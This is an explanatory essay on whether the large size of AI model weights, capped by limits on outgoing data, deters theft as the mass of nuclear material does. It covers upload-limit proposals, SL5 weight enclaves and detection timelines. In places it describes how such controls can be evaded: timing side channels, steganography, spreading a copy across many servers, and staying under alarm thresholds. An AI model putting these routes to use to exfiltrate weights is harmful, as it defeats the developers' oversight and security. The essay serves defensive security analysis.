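# The file size of frontier AI model weights compared with the mass of fissile material as a barrier to theft

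## What is being compared: the size of a weights file and the mass of nuclear material

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training, which its developer stores in a file. For frontier models, the most capable models of 2026, the file ranges from several hundred gigabytes to several terabytes. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's permission or controls. AI companies therefore work hard to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of data from their systems.

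One defense against theft relies on the size of the weights file. A developer can enforce an egress cap, which limits how much data may leave a protected computing environment per second, per day or in total. Several terabytes then take a long time to get out, which leaves more time to notice the attempt. The cap is meant to make a weights file hard to move, much as ten tonnes of natural uranium would be hard to steal unnoticed even if the locks were poor. But the nuclear material that matters most is not heavy, and a terabyte is not much data for a fast connection, so the comparison needs care with the numbers on both sides.

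### Weights, parameters and the arithmetic of file size

A language model takes in text as tokens, units of about four characters of English, and computes which token should come next. The computation is mostly multiplication and addition, and the weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts from random values and adjusts them over weeks or months on thousands of chips. The developer's spending on training produces one particular set of numbers. Inference, or running the finished model to answer requests, uses these numbers without changing them.

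Weights make up almost all of the data needed to run a model. The file listing for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code*, an open-weight model whose weights anyone can download, totals 595 GB. The weights fill 64 files averaging a little over 9 GB each, while the settings file that describes the model's architecture is about 5 kilobytes and the small programs included with it are also kilobytes in size. The developer of a closed model keeps the equivalent files private, so a thief would have to take or reconstruct them too, but they add almost nothing to the total size.

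Open-weight releases also show how quickly outsiders can put a weights file to use. Moonshot AI released the weights of a larger model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted on 27 July that seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. A thief's position would be somewhat different, because Moonshot had announced the release weeks ahead and recommends particular software for running the model, and some of the providers may have had help. Even so, a competent and well-equipped thief could probably soon get whatever else was needed to run a stolen model.

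Running the model still requires powerful hardware. *Kimi-K3 GGUF* (2026), a shrunken version of the same model, was prepared by someone who does not own enough hardware to run it and relied on other users for test results. Moonshot's model card, as it appears in Dell's catalog, lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as the compatible platform. That requirement rules out most hobbyists, but not a company with a server room, and still less a government.

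The size of the file follows from two numbers, how many parameters the model has and how many bits the developer uses to store each one:

file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits. To serve a model, they often round its weights to coarser 8-bit or 4-bit values, which is called quantization and loses some accuracy. A model with a trillion parameters takes 2 TB at 16 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits.

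Network engineers count in bits rather than bytes, so the time to move a file is

time in seconds = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ rate in bits per second

The 2 TB file is 16 trillion bits. At 10 Gbit/s, a speed that a single server connection can reach, transferring it takes about 27 minutes. At 100 Mbit/s, closer to the speed of a home broadband line, it takes 44 hours, and at 1 Mbit/s it takes 185 days. These are minimum times, since they assume that nothing else is using the line and that the transfer wastes none of its capacity.

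### How large the files are now

The largest open-weight models of 2026 are the best public guide to current sizes. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of its model of that name, reports 2.8 trillion parameters, with weights stored in a 4-bit format, MXFP4. The formula gives 1.4 TB, but the published files total 1.56 TB, or nearly 4.5 bits per parameter. Part of the excess comes from the format, which adds a shared scaling factor for each small block of weights, and the rest presumably comes from parts of the model kept at higher precision. Estimates from the formula are therefore accurate to about 10%, which is enough for most purposes here.

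Two features of Kimi K3 affect the calculation of its file size. First, it is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain 896 separate sub-networks, or experts, of which it uses 16 for any given token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at one time. This makes the model cheaper to run but doesn't shrink the file a thief must take, which has to contain every expert because different tokens use different ones. Second, Moonshot did the later stages of training with the 4-bit format already in place. Estimates of how much data a thief must move often assume 16 bits per parameter, which overstates the amount by a factor of more than three for a model built like this one.

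Moonshot followed it with Kimi K3.1 Pro and released the weights on Hugging Face on 5 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model again has 2.8 trillion parameters. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report for the Chinese technology site IT Home, puts the weights at about 5.6 TB in a 16-bit format and about 1.4 TB at 4 bits, and says a single consumer machine has essentially no chance of running them. The report also places the model first among open-weight models, and thirteenth overall, in a ranking of AI agents based on real users' sessions. Open models are therefore close enough to the frontier for their sizes to be informative, though they are not the models a thief would most want.

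A week earlier, the French company Mistral had released the weights of Mistral Large 4. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same parameter count as the worked example above, so the weights would also take up 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter or 0.5 TB at 4 bits.

The version of Kimi K3 in *Kimi-K3 GGUF* shows that the other term of the formula can also change. It contains only the text part of the model, at an average of 2.67 bits per parameter, and takes up 0.93 TB, compared with 1.56 TB for the original. One volunteer using public tools achieved this compression factor (how many times smaller the file becomes) of about 1.7.

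The table applies the transfer formula to these files.

| File | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 46 days |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, as published | 0.595 TB | 8 minutes | 13 hours | 55 days |
| Kimi K3, text only, 2.67 bits | 0.93 TB | 12 minutes | 21 hours | 86 days |
| Kimi K3, as published | 1.56 TB | 21 minutes | 35 hours | 144 days |
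| 1 trillion parameters, 16 bits | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 75 minutes | 5 days | 519 days |

Less is known about the file sizes of closed models. In the period of Claude 2, which the American company Anthropic released in 2023, VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* described Claude's weights as a terabyte-sized file and reported that Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, spent more time protecting it than on anything else. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 refers to "multi-terabyte model weights". This doesn't establish how many parameters the models have, because two terabytes could hold 1 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, 2 trillion at 8 bits or 4 trillion at 4 bits. But it suggests that Anthropic's files are about as large as the largest open ones, or somewhat larger.

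### Significant quantities

The usual yardstick for nuclear material is the "significant quantity" set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. The 2022 edition of the agency's *Safeguards Glossary* defines this as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. The amount is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235.

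Both quantities are small, and one person could lift either. Plutonium metal in its densest form weighs almost 20 grams per cubic centimeter, so 8 kg of it fills about 0.4 liters, a ball about 9 cm across, the size of a small grapefruit. At 90% enrichment, 25 kg of uranium-235 comes in about 28 kg of metal, which fills about 1.5 liters.

The significant quantities for dilute material are much larger. For uranium below 20% enrichment, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235, which requires 10 tonnes of natural uranium because only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235. The figure is 20 tonnes for both thorium and depleted uranium, which enrichment plants leave behind. A bomb-maker who starts from natural uranium has to move 1,250 times as much mass as one who starts with plutonium metal.

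The 8 kg figure allows for losses in processing and is used to set how often inspectors must visit. It is often misread as the least that makes a bomb, an error Moore (2025) corrects in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore points out that if the IAEA adopted that number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it can hardly afford, so the choice of figure has become political as well as technical.

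The thresholds for guarding against theft are even lower. An international convention on physical protection requires the strictest security for Category I material. According to the *Research Update* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, this category starts at 2 kg of unirradiated plutonium or 5 kg of unirradiated uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Two kilograms of plutonium metal would fit in a teacup. The thresholds are a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth of its figure for uranium.

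### What mass does in nuclear security, and what it does not do

Weight and bulk hinder theft when the material is dilute or comes in large pieces. Stealing ten tonnes of natural uranium would require a truck, loading equipment and time on site. Weight and bulk are even greater obstacles to stealing spent reactor fuel. A typical fuel assembly from a pressurized-water reactor is about four meters long and weighs well over half a tonne. Only around 1% of that is plutonium, so a thief would need roughly two assemblies to get one significant quantity. Fuel fresh from a reactor is also so radioactive that a person standing next to it without shielding would receive a fatal dose within minutes, and operators move it under water or in casks that can weigh a hundred tonnes.

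Dilute forms cause a second delay after the theft. The IAEA publishes estimates of conversion time, which is how long it takes to turn each form into finished metal parts for a weapon, assuming the necessary plant already exists and works.

| Material | Mass to move for one significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal, at 90% | about 28 kg | 7 to 10 days |
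| Plutonium in spent fuel | more than a tonne of fuel assemblies | 1 to 3 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3 to 12 months |
| Depleted uranium or thorium | 20 tonnes | 3 to 12 months |

The mass of concentrated plutonium and highly enriched uranium does almost nothing to prevent theft, and states and operators protect these materials in other ways. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) describes armed guards, fortified barriers and, more recently, defenses against computer intrusion. It explains that so much effort goes into protecting the material because a group outside government might be able to build a crude device using public information, so obtaining the material is generally the main obstacle.

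Inside the barriers, operators keep the material in vaults and place radiation detectors at the exits, which can detect a quantity far too small to notice by its weight. They also measure their stock and compare it with their records, so that a missing kilogram shows up as a discrepancy. A thief who takes very small amounts at a time is trying to stay within the error of those measurements. IAEA inspectors run the same kind of checks on governments, aiming to conclude for each accounting period that no significant quantity has gone missing.

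Nuclear security follows two principles, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Under defense in depth, several independent barriers protect each target, so that no single failure is enough to allow a theft. Under the graded approach, the most sensitive material gets the strictest protection. Since that material is also the most compact, the strictest protection applies where mass does the least to prevent theft. The idea that fissile material is too heavy to steal fits ore, drums of oxide and spent fuel, which are the forms that a thief in a hurry would avoid.

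### The analogy, stated precisely

An egress cap is meant to make a weights file more like natural uranium than plutonium metal, in that a useful amount cannot be taken out quickly. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) announced early controls on outgoing bandwidth and explained that they can "leverage model weight size to create a security advantage". Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists such controls first among ten notable measures for protecting weights, and gives their purpose as making large-scale exfiltration "more time-consuming and detectable", as theft of a spent fuel assembly would be.

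The size of a weights file protects it from theft only if the file is large relative to the capacity of the channel used to remove it. Ten tonnes of uranium is far too heavy for a person to carry but is an ordinary load for a heavy truck. A 2 TB file can be sent over an open 10 Gbit/s line in under half an hour, which makes it more like a piece of plutonium that fits in a coat pocket than a fuel assembly. With a cap of 1 Mbit/s, the same transfer would take about half a year. The file must also be large relative to the capacity of every other way out of the building, because a network cap does not slow down someone who leaves with the file on a portable drive.

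Most of the other measures on Anthropic's list are more like a vault than a load that is hard to carry. A second employee must approve access to the weights, staff computers run only pre-approved software, and a central system monitors logs for unusual patterns. The cap is one barrier among several, which is defense in depth in the nuclear sense.

Stolen weights can be put to use sooner than any bulky nuclear material. Spent fuel is slow to remove, and the thief then faces months of chemical work. A weights file needs no such processing, and a thief with servers ready could run the model soon after the transfer finished. In the IAEA's terms, the weights' conversion time is at the short end of the scale or below it. Any delay the developer wants therefore has to come from the cap, before the transfer is complete.

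A developer can also use the transfer formula to find the cap on outgoing traffic needed for a chosen delay. Suppose the developer wants the weights of a model the size of Kimi K3, at 1.56 TB, to take at least 30 days to transfer out. All outgoing traffic that a thief could use must then stay below 52 GB a day, or about 4.8 Mbit/s. If the thief can first halve the file, the cap must fall to 26 GB a day to keep the same delay, just as halving the significant quantity would require the IAEA to inspect twice as often. For a model twice the size, the cap could rise to 104 GB a day.

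## The view that a hard cap on outgoing data can keep weights in

A cap that delays a thief by 30 days helps only if somebody notices the theft within that time. Some researchers hope to set the cap so low that the file cannot get out while the model is still worth stealing, which would make noticing the attempt much less important. The cap could also keep working after an attacker takes over the data center's computers, because it acts on the cable that leaves the building. Cryptographers proposed something similar for secret keys about twenty years ago, and their results show fairly precisely what conditions the idea needs.

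### Secrets made large on purpose

In February 2013 Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption method, told a conference in San Francisco that defenders should plan for spying software that is already in their computers and that they cannot find. Such software has to send out what it finds through a narrow channel. *Prepare for 'post-crypto world', warns godfather of encryption* (Leyden, 2013) reports that Shamir proposed making the secret too big for the channel, so that Coca-Cola, for example, would keep its recipe in a file of 1 TB rather than 1 KB. Ron Rivest, another of RSA's inventors, asked what would stop the software from compressing the file first. The panel then moved on to disguising file names.

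Lipton (2013), in *Cryptography Is Dead?*, compared Shamir's idea to physical weight. The Smithsonian keeps the Hope Diamond behind thick glass, while a Rodin statue gets no such protection, because the diamond weighs about 9 grams and the statue about 5.4 tonnes. Di Crescenzo, Lipton and Walfish (2006) had already introduced the bounded retrieval model, which assumes that an intruder can compute anything but can carry away only a limited amount of data. The server holds a very large secret and reads only a small part of it for each task, so the secret's size adds little to the server's work but makes theft much harder. *Leakage Resilience and the Bounded Retrieval Model*, by Alwen, Dodis and Wichs, surveys the wider field, in which the intruder may return many times and choose what to take each time, as long as the total stays under the limit.

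Big-key encryption, which cryptographers had made practical by 2016, encrypts messages with such a key. Sender and receiver share a random key of, say, 1 TB. For each message the sender draws a fresh random number, and a public function turns it into a list of about 500 positions in the key. The sender reads the bits at those positions, condenses them into an ordinary short key and encrypts the message with that. The random number is sent with the message so the receiver can look up the same positions. A thief who doesn't know in advance which 500 bits a message will use needs most of the terabyte. Bellare and Dai (2017) made such schemes faster by reading whole blocks of the key instead of single bits, since fetching data from slow storage takes most of the time.

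### Why the guarantee needs a random key

A random key of k bits is equally likely to be any of 2^k strings. A leak of ℓ bits can take only 2^ℓ different values, so it cannot identify the key unless ℓ is about as large as k. Compression doesn't help, because it relies on patterns and a random string has none. This is also the answer to Rivest's question. Padding a recipe with a terabyte of zeros would not protect it, because the zeros compress to almost nothing, so the large file has to be random and every part of it has to be necessary.

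The best an intruder can do is to take a blurred copy. Suppose the leak is a tenth of the size of the key. An intruder who copies the first tenth exactly has to guess the rest by coin toss, and gets 55% of all positions right. A cleverer summary of the whole key, based on error-correcting codes, gets about 68% right. In general, if the leak is a fraction λ of the key, the chance of knowing all the bits at p random positions is about

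chance = (1 − e)^p, where H(e) = 1 − λ

Here e is the share of bits that the best summary gets wrong (at most one half), and H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the binary entropy function. If a tenth of the key leaks, e is about 0.32, and with 500 positions the chance is about 2⁻²⁷⁴. Even if half the key leaks, the chance is about 2⁻⁸⁴.

One wrong bit among the 500 spoils the short key, so an approximate copy of a big key is useless. The guarantee does not carry over to weights, mainly because an approximate copy of a model may work nearly as well as the original. Training also leaves patterns in the weights that a thief can use to compress them, as the smaller version of Kimi K3 already suggests. Nobody can prove a minimum size for a stolen model the way cryptographers can for a stolen key, so a developer has to estimate the size of the smallest copy worth having and base the cap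 on that.

Big keys also protect only secrecy. An intruder can still forge a signature by having the compromised computer produce a valid one, which is short enough to send out. Similarly, an intruder who cannot remove a model's weights may still be able to run the model where it is and take the answers.

Weights have one advantage over the secrets in big-key systems, because AI developers already make their models large to improve capability. In a big-key system, the owner must first generate a large secret, which makes setup slow, as *IBE with Incompressible Master Secret and Small Identity Secrets* (2022) explains.

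### A limit on everything the model ever sends out

Ryan Greenblatt applied the idea to AI in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Suppose a developer limits the data that may leave the servers running a model, over the model's whole life, to less than the size of the weights. An attacker then cannot get the weights out over the network even with full control of those servers. Customers' answers have to fit under the same limit, so the proposal depends on how the total output compares with the file:

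output ÷ file size = (tokens sent out per parameter × bits per token) ÷ bits per parameter

Greenblatt estimates the first term from the number of training tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a developer gets the most capable model for a given training budget by using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Greenblatt doubts that inference tokens will exceed training tokens by more than a factor of 10 or 100, and thinks there may well be fewer inference tokens than training tokens. Customers could in principle run the model on far more tokens, but he expects the developer to react before the gap grows too wide, because once inference takes most of the computing budget, it makes sense to put more computing into training a better model.

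At 20 tokens per parameter and 16 bits per token, the output is 20 times as large as a 16-bit weights file, so the developer has to send less to bring the output below the size of the file. Most of the tokens a model processes are in its prompts, which do not have to go back out. The model's intermediate reasoning can usually stay inside too, and if the model writes several drafts, only the best one needs to leave. Researchers who use the model heavily can work on servers in an adjoining zone with its own limit.

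The proposal reduces outgoing data most by using a weaker model whose theft the developer could accept. This model runs on both sides of the boundary and predicts the stronger model's answers, so only the corrections have to cross. Greenblatt hopes to reach 0.1 bit per token this way. At that rate, 20 tokens per parameter take up 2 bits per parameter, which is an eighth of the size of a 16-bit weight file or half that of a 4-bit one. With a hundred times as many tokens, though, the output is again 12.5 times the size of the 16-bit file.

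The argument about incentives seems to me the weakest step, if one thinks about what else a developer could do.

A developer facing heavy inference costs can train a better model, or it can train a smaller one for longer so that each answer costs less. Greenblatt grants that developers train their second-tier models the second way, so the cap would protect those models less well. A later shift to smaller models made him less hopeful about the approach in general.

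### Counting bits on a cable

Counting the bits that leave through a cable is a much smaller job than keeping attackers out of a large software system, which requires the owner to find the exploitable flaws in many constantly changing programs. A bit counter works the same way whatever the bits mean, needs no internet connection, and can be simple enough for engineers to build several versions from scratch.

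In Greenblatt's sketch, the data center has thick concrete walls and a single entrance for everything, including the power and data cables. Optical splitters copy the outgoing signal to several independent counters. Some of the counters are made by a different manufacturing process, in case the usual one has introduced a hardware backdoor. Staff read the totals from a display attached to each counter. The outgoing cable is too slow to carry the weights out quickly, so some protection remains if every counter fails. Incoming traffic can be far heavier and could use cables that physically carry data in only one direction.

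The equipment for a cap should be cheap. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on the links between an AI data center and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the center's upfront cost, using technology that already exists in commodity hardware. Those taps are meant to let an outsider check how the owner uses the chips, but they sit at the same point on the network as a cap would. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside the center would add roughly 0.2% to 1.5% to the upfront cost.

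However, an attacker can also send information through the timing of messages, which a simple count of bits would miss. Greenblatt thinks a developer can keep such side channels negligible, but adds that this might require keeping the computers that operate the cable free of compromise. So the cap may hold even if an attacker controls every server that runs the model, but perhaps not if the attacker also controls the computers that operate the cable.

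### The calculation for a future model, and the odds

Greenblatt tests the idea on GPT-6, which was hypothetical in 2024. He assumes that GPT-4's weights compress to 1 TB and that each generation has ten times as many parameters as the last, which puts GPT-6 at 100 TB, or 10¹⁴ bytes. He then imagines the model writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the 8 billion people on Earth, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total. At 0.1 bits per token, the books take up 8 × 10¹³ bits, or about 10¹³ bytes, which is a tenth of the size of the weights.

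As a check, he starts from Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion words a day. If a tenth of that came from GPT-4 and output grows tenfold with each generation, GPT-6 would produce about 2 × 10¹⁴ tokens in six months, a quarter of the first figure.

The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions, as the same calculation with other values shows.

| Bits per token | Output of 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens | Compared with a 100 TB file | Compared with Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) |
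|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 TB | 0.1 times | 6 times |
| 1 | 100 TB | equal | 64 times |
| 16 | 1,600 TB | 16 times | about 1,000 times |

An early experiment in the same post got below 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. A developer with a file as small as Kimi K3's would have to serve far fewer tokens than in the example to stay under the limit.

The cap may still help when the output is larger than the file, because an attacker can use only part of the outgoing traffic. Most of that traffic is answers to real customers, who may notice if the quality drops. The developer can also reorder the model's neurons regularly. If done consistently, this doesn't change the model's behavior, but pieces of the file copied at different times no longer fit together without extra work.

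Greenblatt worked out the strong version of the proposal in the most detail, but thought it would probably fail. He gave about a 25% chance that it could, relatively cheaply, force attackers to break the data center's physical security to get the weights, for example by carrying them out on a thumb drive. He gave about a 60% chance that serious effort on compressing outputs and restricting uploads would provide a useful line of defense, even without strong guarantees. These are informed guesses, since he is not a security expert and had spent 30 to 50 hours on the subject.

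### Few people need the file itself

A strict cap on outgoing data is tolerable only if hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to move the weights. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in his 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that hardly anyone does. He was responding to people who think that AI companies cannot keep out the most capable state attackers, or could do so only by crippling their own research. He concedes much of this for algorithmic secrets, which an employee can remember and pass on in a sentence or two. He argues that weights are different because the files are large, or "weighty", and engineers can build limits on transfer speed into the cables.

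Almost all uses of AI, including most research inside the companies, require only sending the model requests and reading its answers. Brundage compares weights to the private keys of the authorities that certify websites. Billions of people rely on these keys, but almost nobody needs to handle them, and their owners routinely keep them safe. He wants weights to be like a USB stick in a safe at the bottom of a deep vault. Approved kinds of requests and answers would pass in and out, up to a daily volume limit. Anything else would trigger a review, and several people would have to approve any transfer of the weights themselves.

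The comparison with private keys supports the point about access better than the point about size. A private key is tiny, and its owners protect it by keeping it locked away and using it for only one narrow job. A model has to do many jobs and produce long answers, so the system that holds it must be allowed to send out much more data. The size of the weights file matters because a cap on outgoing data may be high enough to let the answers through but too low to let the weights out.

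Companies would also have to keep every copy of the weights inside the data center, because a cap on its outgoing data does not protect a copy on a laptop. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to confine them increasingly to data centers.

### Weight enclaves in the SL5 standard

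The most detailed plan for such a vault is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest of five levels that the research organization RAND set out in 2024. A system at this level could plausibly withstand the world's most capable attackers, equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a single operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft is mainly meant for a company close to automating AI research, whose models would create more value through internal work than through serving customers.

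The plan has two nested zones. The outer one, the SL5 network, has no connection to any external network. It contains the weight enclaves, isolated zones that hold every system with direct access to the weights, including the training, inference and fine-tuning systems. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and researchers may not write and run code there interactively. Research experiments by AI models run in the outer zone.

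Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues intend this limit to "prevent weight exfiltration, even if attempts go undetected". They also call for monitoring, including checks for steganography (hiding data inside ordinary-looking messages), but rely on the hardware limit if monitoring fails. To save bandwidth, a developer can strip the model's reasoning from its answers, send only summaries of results, or put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave. The model could also send out a high-level plan for an experiment for weaker models outside to carry out.

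All of this depends on the protected models being "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If they are not, the developer needs other controls. Greenblatt's proposal depends on the same ratio of model size to output, but an internal research model is more likely to meet the condition than a popular public service. The draft leaves the bandwidth limits to be set according to the size of the model and the expected attacker, so nobody can yet check whether a working AI company could operate within them.

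### What a cap costs a developer with several sites

Each weight enclave has to be in a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. Any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. This seriously restricts a company that trains one model in several data centers at once.

When several sites train a model together, each usually trains its own copy on different data, and after every step the sites combine their gradients, the corrections that training computes for the weights. A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so it is about as large as the weights file. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, use the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Each exchange involves about 1.34 TB, and a step takes on the order of 10 seconds, so training needs roughly 100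 GB per second. If a cap made it take 30 days to send out one copy of the weights, a single uncompressed exchange would take about as long.

Some training methods need much less communication. With DiLoCo, each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before the sites compare results. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained a small model on two machines and exchanged results every 500 steps, traffic between the machines fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, however, that would still mean sending more than a terabyte about every 83 minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin want to use bandwidth limits to stop training, so that a developer can prove to outsiders that it is only running models. They found that a limit of 1 MB per second, or 86 GB a day, was enough to stop training in their small setup. Keeping Kimi K3's weights in for 30 days would require a stricter cap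 of 52 GB a day.

The remaining option is to use couriers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites doing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) could exchange gradients once a day on physical media. A terabyte or two fits easily on one drive. But a pocket-sized drive is the kind of compact object the cap was meant to rule out, and its safety depends on encryption and guards instead of size.

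Serving a model from several sites is easier than training it across them, because the copies do not need to exchange gradients. The developer can deliver each new version by courier. But the caps add up. If ten sites may each send out 52 GB a day, a thief with access to all ten can take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in 3 days instead of 30. To keep the 30-day delay, the developer has to divide one site's allowance among all ten, so adding sites does not increase the total amount of text the model can send out.

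That allowance is small if the weights have to stay in for years. Keeping a file the size of Kimi K3 in for two years requires capping all outgoing data at about 2.1 GB a day, or 25 KB per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin use 2 bytes per token, which makes this about 12,000 tokens per second, roughly what one GPU can generate under favorable conditions. Greenblatt's 0.1 bit per token would make it about 2 million, or the output of some 200 GPUs. A research group might manage with that output, but a company with millions of customers could not.

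Under SL5 those customers would have no direct access anyway, because the network has no outside connections. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all at this level. The draft allows inference for internal use. Staff need not move to remote data centers, since offices that meet the same physical standards can join the SL5 network over encrypted links. The draft leaves open whether such long-distance links can withstand a state attacker. If they cannot, Thiergart and colleagues expect that relying on physical media would severely constrain training across several sites or rule it out.

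## The view that size only buys time to catch a thief

A company with millions of customers has to set its cap on outgoing data too high to keep the weights in for years, so a patient thief could get the whole file out in weeks or months. People with a more modest view of the cap accept this. They want it to slow the theft enough for someone to notice and stop it, so in their view its value depends on the alarms and the people who answer them.

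### Detection, delay and response

Designers of nuclear security use sensors and guards to detect an intruder, barriers to delay the intruder, and an armed force to respond. A barrier helps only by the time it adds after the alarm. For example, a thief might need 1 minute to get over the fence, 5 to cut through a door, 10 to open the vault and 4 to leave with the material, while the guards need 8 minutes to arrive. If an alarm sounds as the thief comes over the fence, the thief still needs 19 minutes and the guards get there in time. If the first alarm sounds when the vault opens, the first 16 minutes of delay are wasted, and the guards arrive too late because the thief needs only 4 more minutes.

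Designers therefore look for the last point on the thief's route at which an alarm still leaves enough time to stop the theft. Here that point comes 8 minutes before the end, partway through opening the vault. A later alarm can still help an investigation.

A developer can apply the same test to an egress cap. The cap of 52 GB a day would make copying Kimi K3's weights take 30 days, so a developer who needs two days to cut off the transfer after an alarm must have the alarm by day 28. On an uncapped 10 Gbit/s line, copying the file takes 21 minutes, and probably only an automatic block would be fast enough to stop it.

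An incident at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how long detection and response can take. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blogger's summary (2026) of the company's report, contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April 2026 and obtained a key to several of the company's models. One of these, Mythos Preview, was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could use the models but never reached the weights.

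If a thief had spent those two weeks copying a file the size of Kimi K3 under a cap of 52 GB a day, they would have had a little under half of it when the company found out. With a cap five times as high, they would have finished in six days. This is one incident, and a large outgoing transfer may be easier to spot than a misused key. Still, it suggests that a cap mainly has to delay a thief until someone notices, since cutting off access can be quick.

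Stopping a data theft partway also achieves less than stopping a nuclear one. Guards who catch a thief at the gate recover all the plutonium, but a thief whose connection is cut keeps everything already copied. Half a weights file is unlikely to work as a model, but the thief could get back in later and copy the rest, so the developer also has to find out how the thief got in. Reordering the model's neurons, as Greenblatt suggested, would make the stolen half harder to combine with one copied later.

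### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of theft by how long they last. A fast theft is over before people can intervene. In the paper's example, a thief controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For Kimi K3, each server would send out 156 MB, which would take about four minutes even if each had its own cap of 52 GB a day. The cap therefore has to apply to the combined output of all servers, as it does with several sites.

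An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives a security team time to detect it and perhaps stop it. To take Kimi K3 in a week, a thief has to move 223 GB a day. A cap on total outgoing data is most useful against thefts in this range, because it can slow a theft that would have taken minutes enough for people to interrupt it.

A slow theft takes months or years, and the model may no longer be worth having by the time the thief has the whole file. A thief could take Kimi K3 over a year by copying only 4.3 GB a day, but Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3's successor little more than three months after Kimi K3's own, so the stolen model would be outdated by the end of that year.

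However, the value a stolen model loses as it ages is mostly commercial. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can help just as much two years later. The old copy becomes less dangerous only if defenses improve or anyone can download an equally capable model. A one-year delay is therefore less useful to a developer worried about misuse than the pace of new releases would suggest.

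Rinberg and colleagues point out that under any detection method, a thief must either take a lot of data quickly and risk getting caught, or stay below the level that triggers an alarm and wait a long time. The cap on outgoing data limits how much a thief can gain by moving quickly, and better detection makes the slower approach take longer. In their example, a thief could take a 1 TB model in about a day if outgoing traffic is about 1 TB a day. With inference verification, which checks answers by re-running requests on a trusted computer, they estimate that an undetected theft would take more than 200 days. This estimate assumes that the thief has no other way to get the data out, such as through a developer's laptop or the timing of messages.

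### Headroom and interrupted service

Customer demand varies, so a developer who sets the cap at the average level of outgoing traffic will have to delay or refuse answers whenever demand is above average. The cap therefore has to be higher than average traffic, and a thief can use whatever capacity customers leave free.

Suppose a small site sends out 5 Mbit/s on average and 10 Mbit/s at its busiest, and the developer sets the cap at 12 Mbit/s. The table shows three ways a thief could take Kimi K3's 1.56 TB from this site.

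| What the thief does | Average rate of theft | Time needed | What the developer could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the whole line | 12 Mbit/s | 12 days | Customers get no answers |
| Fills all the spare capacity | 7 Mbit/s | 21 days | Outgoing traffic stays at the cap day and night |
| Adds a tenth to normal traffic | 0.5 Mbit/s | 289 days | Traffic is 10% higher than expected |

The first row is the worst case, and it assumes that the company would let its service fail for 12 days without investigating. In practice, customers would complain within minutes and engineers would look for the cause. The second thief doesn't disrupt service but removes the normal difference in traffic between busy and quiet hours, which even a simple chart would show. The third thief's traffic might be mistaken for ordinary growth.

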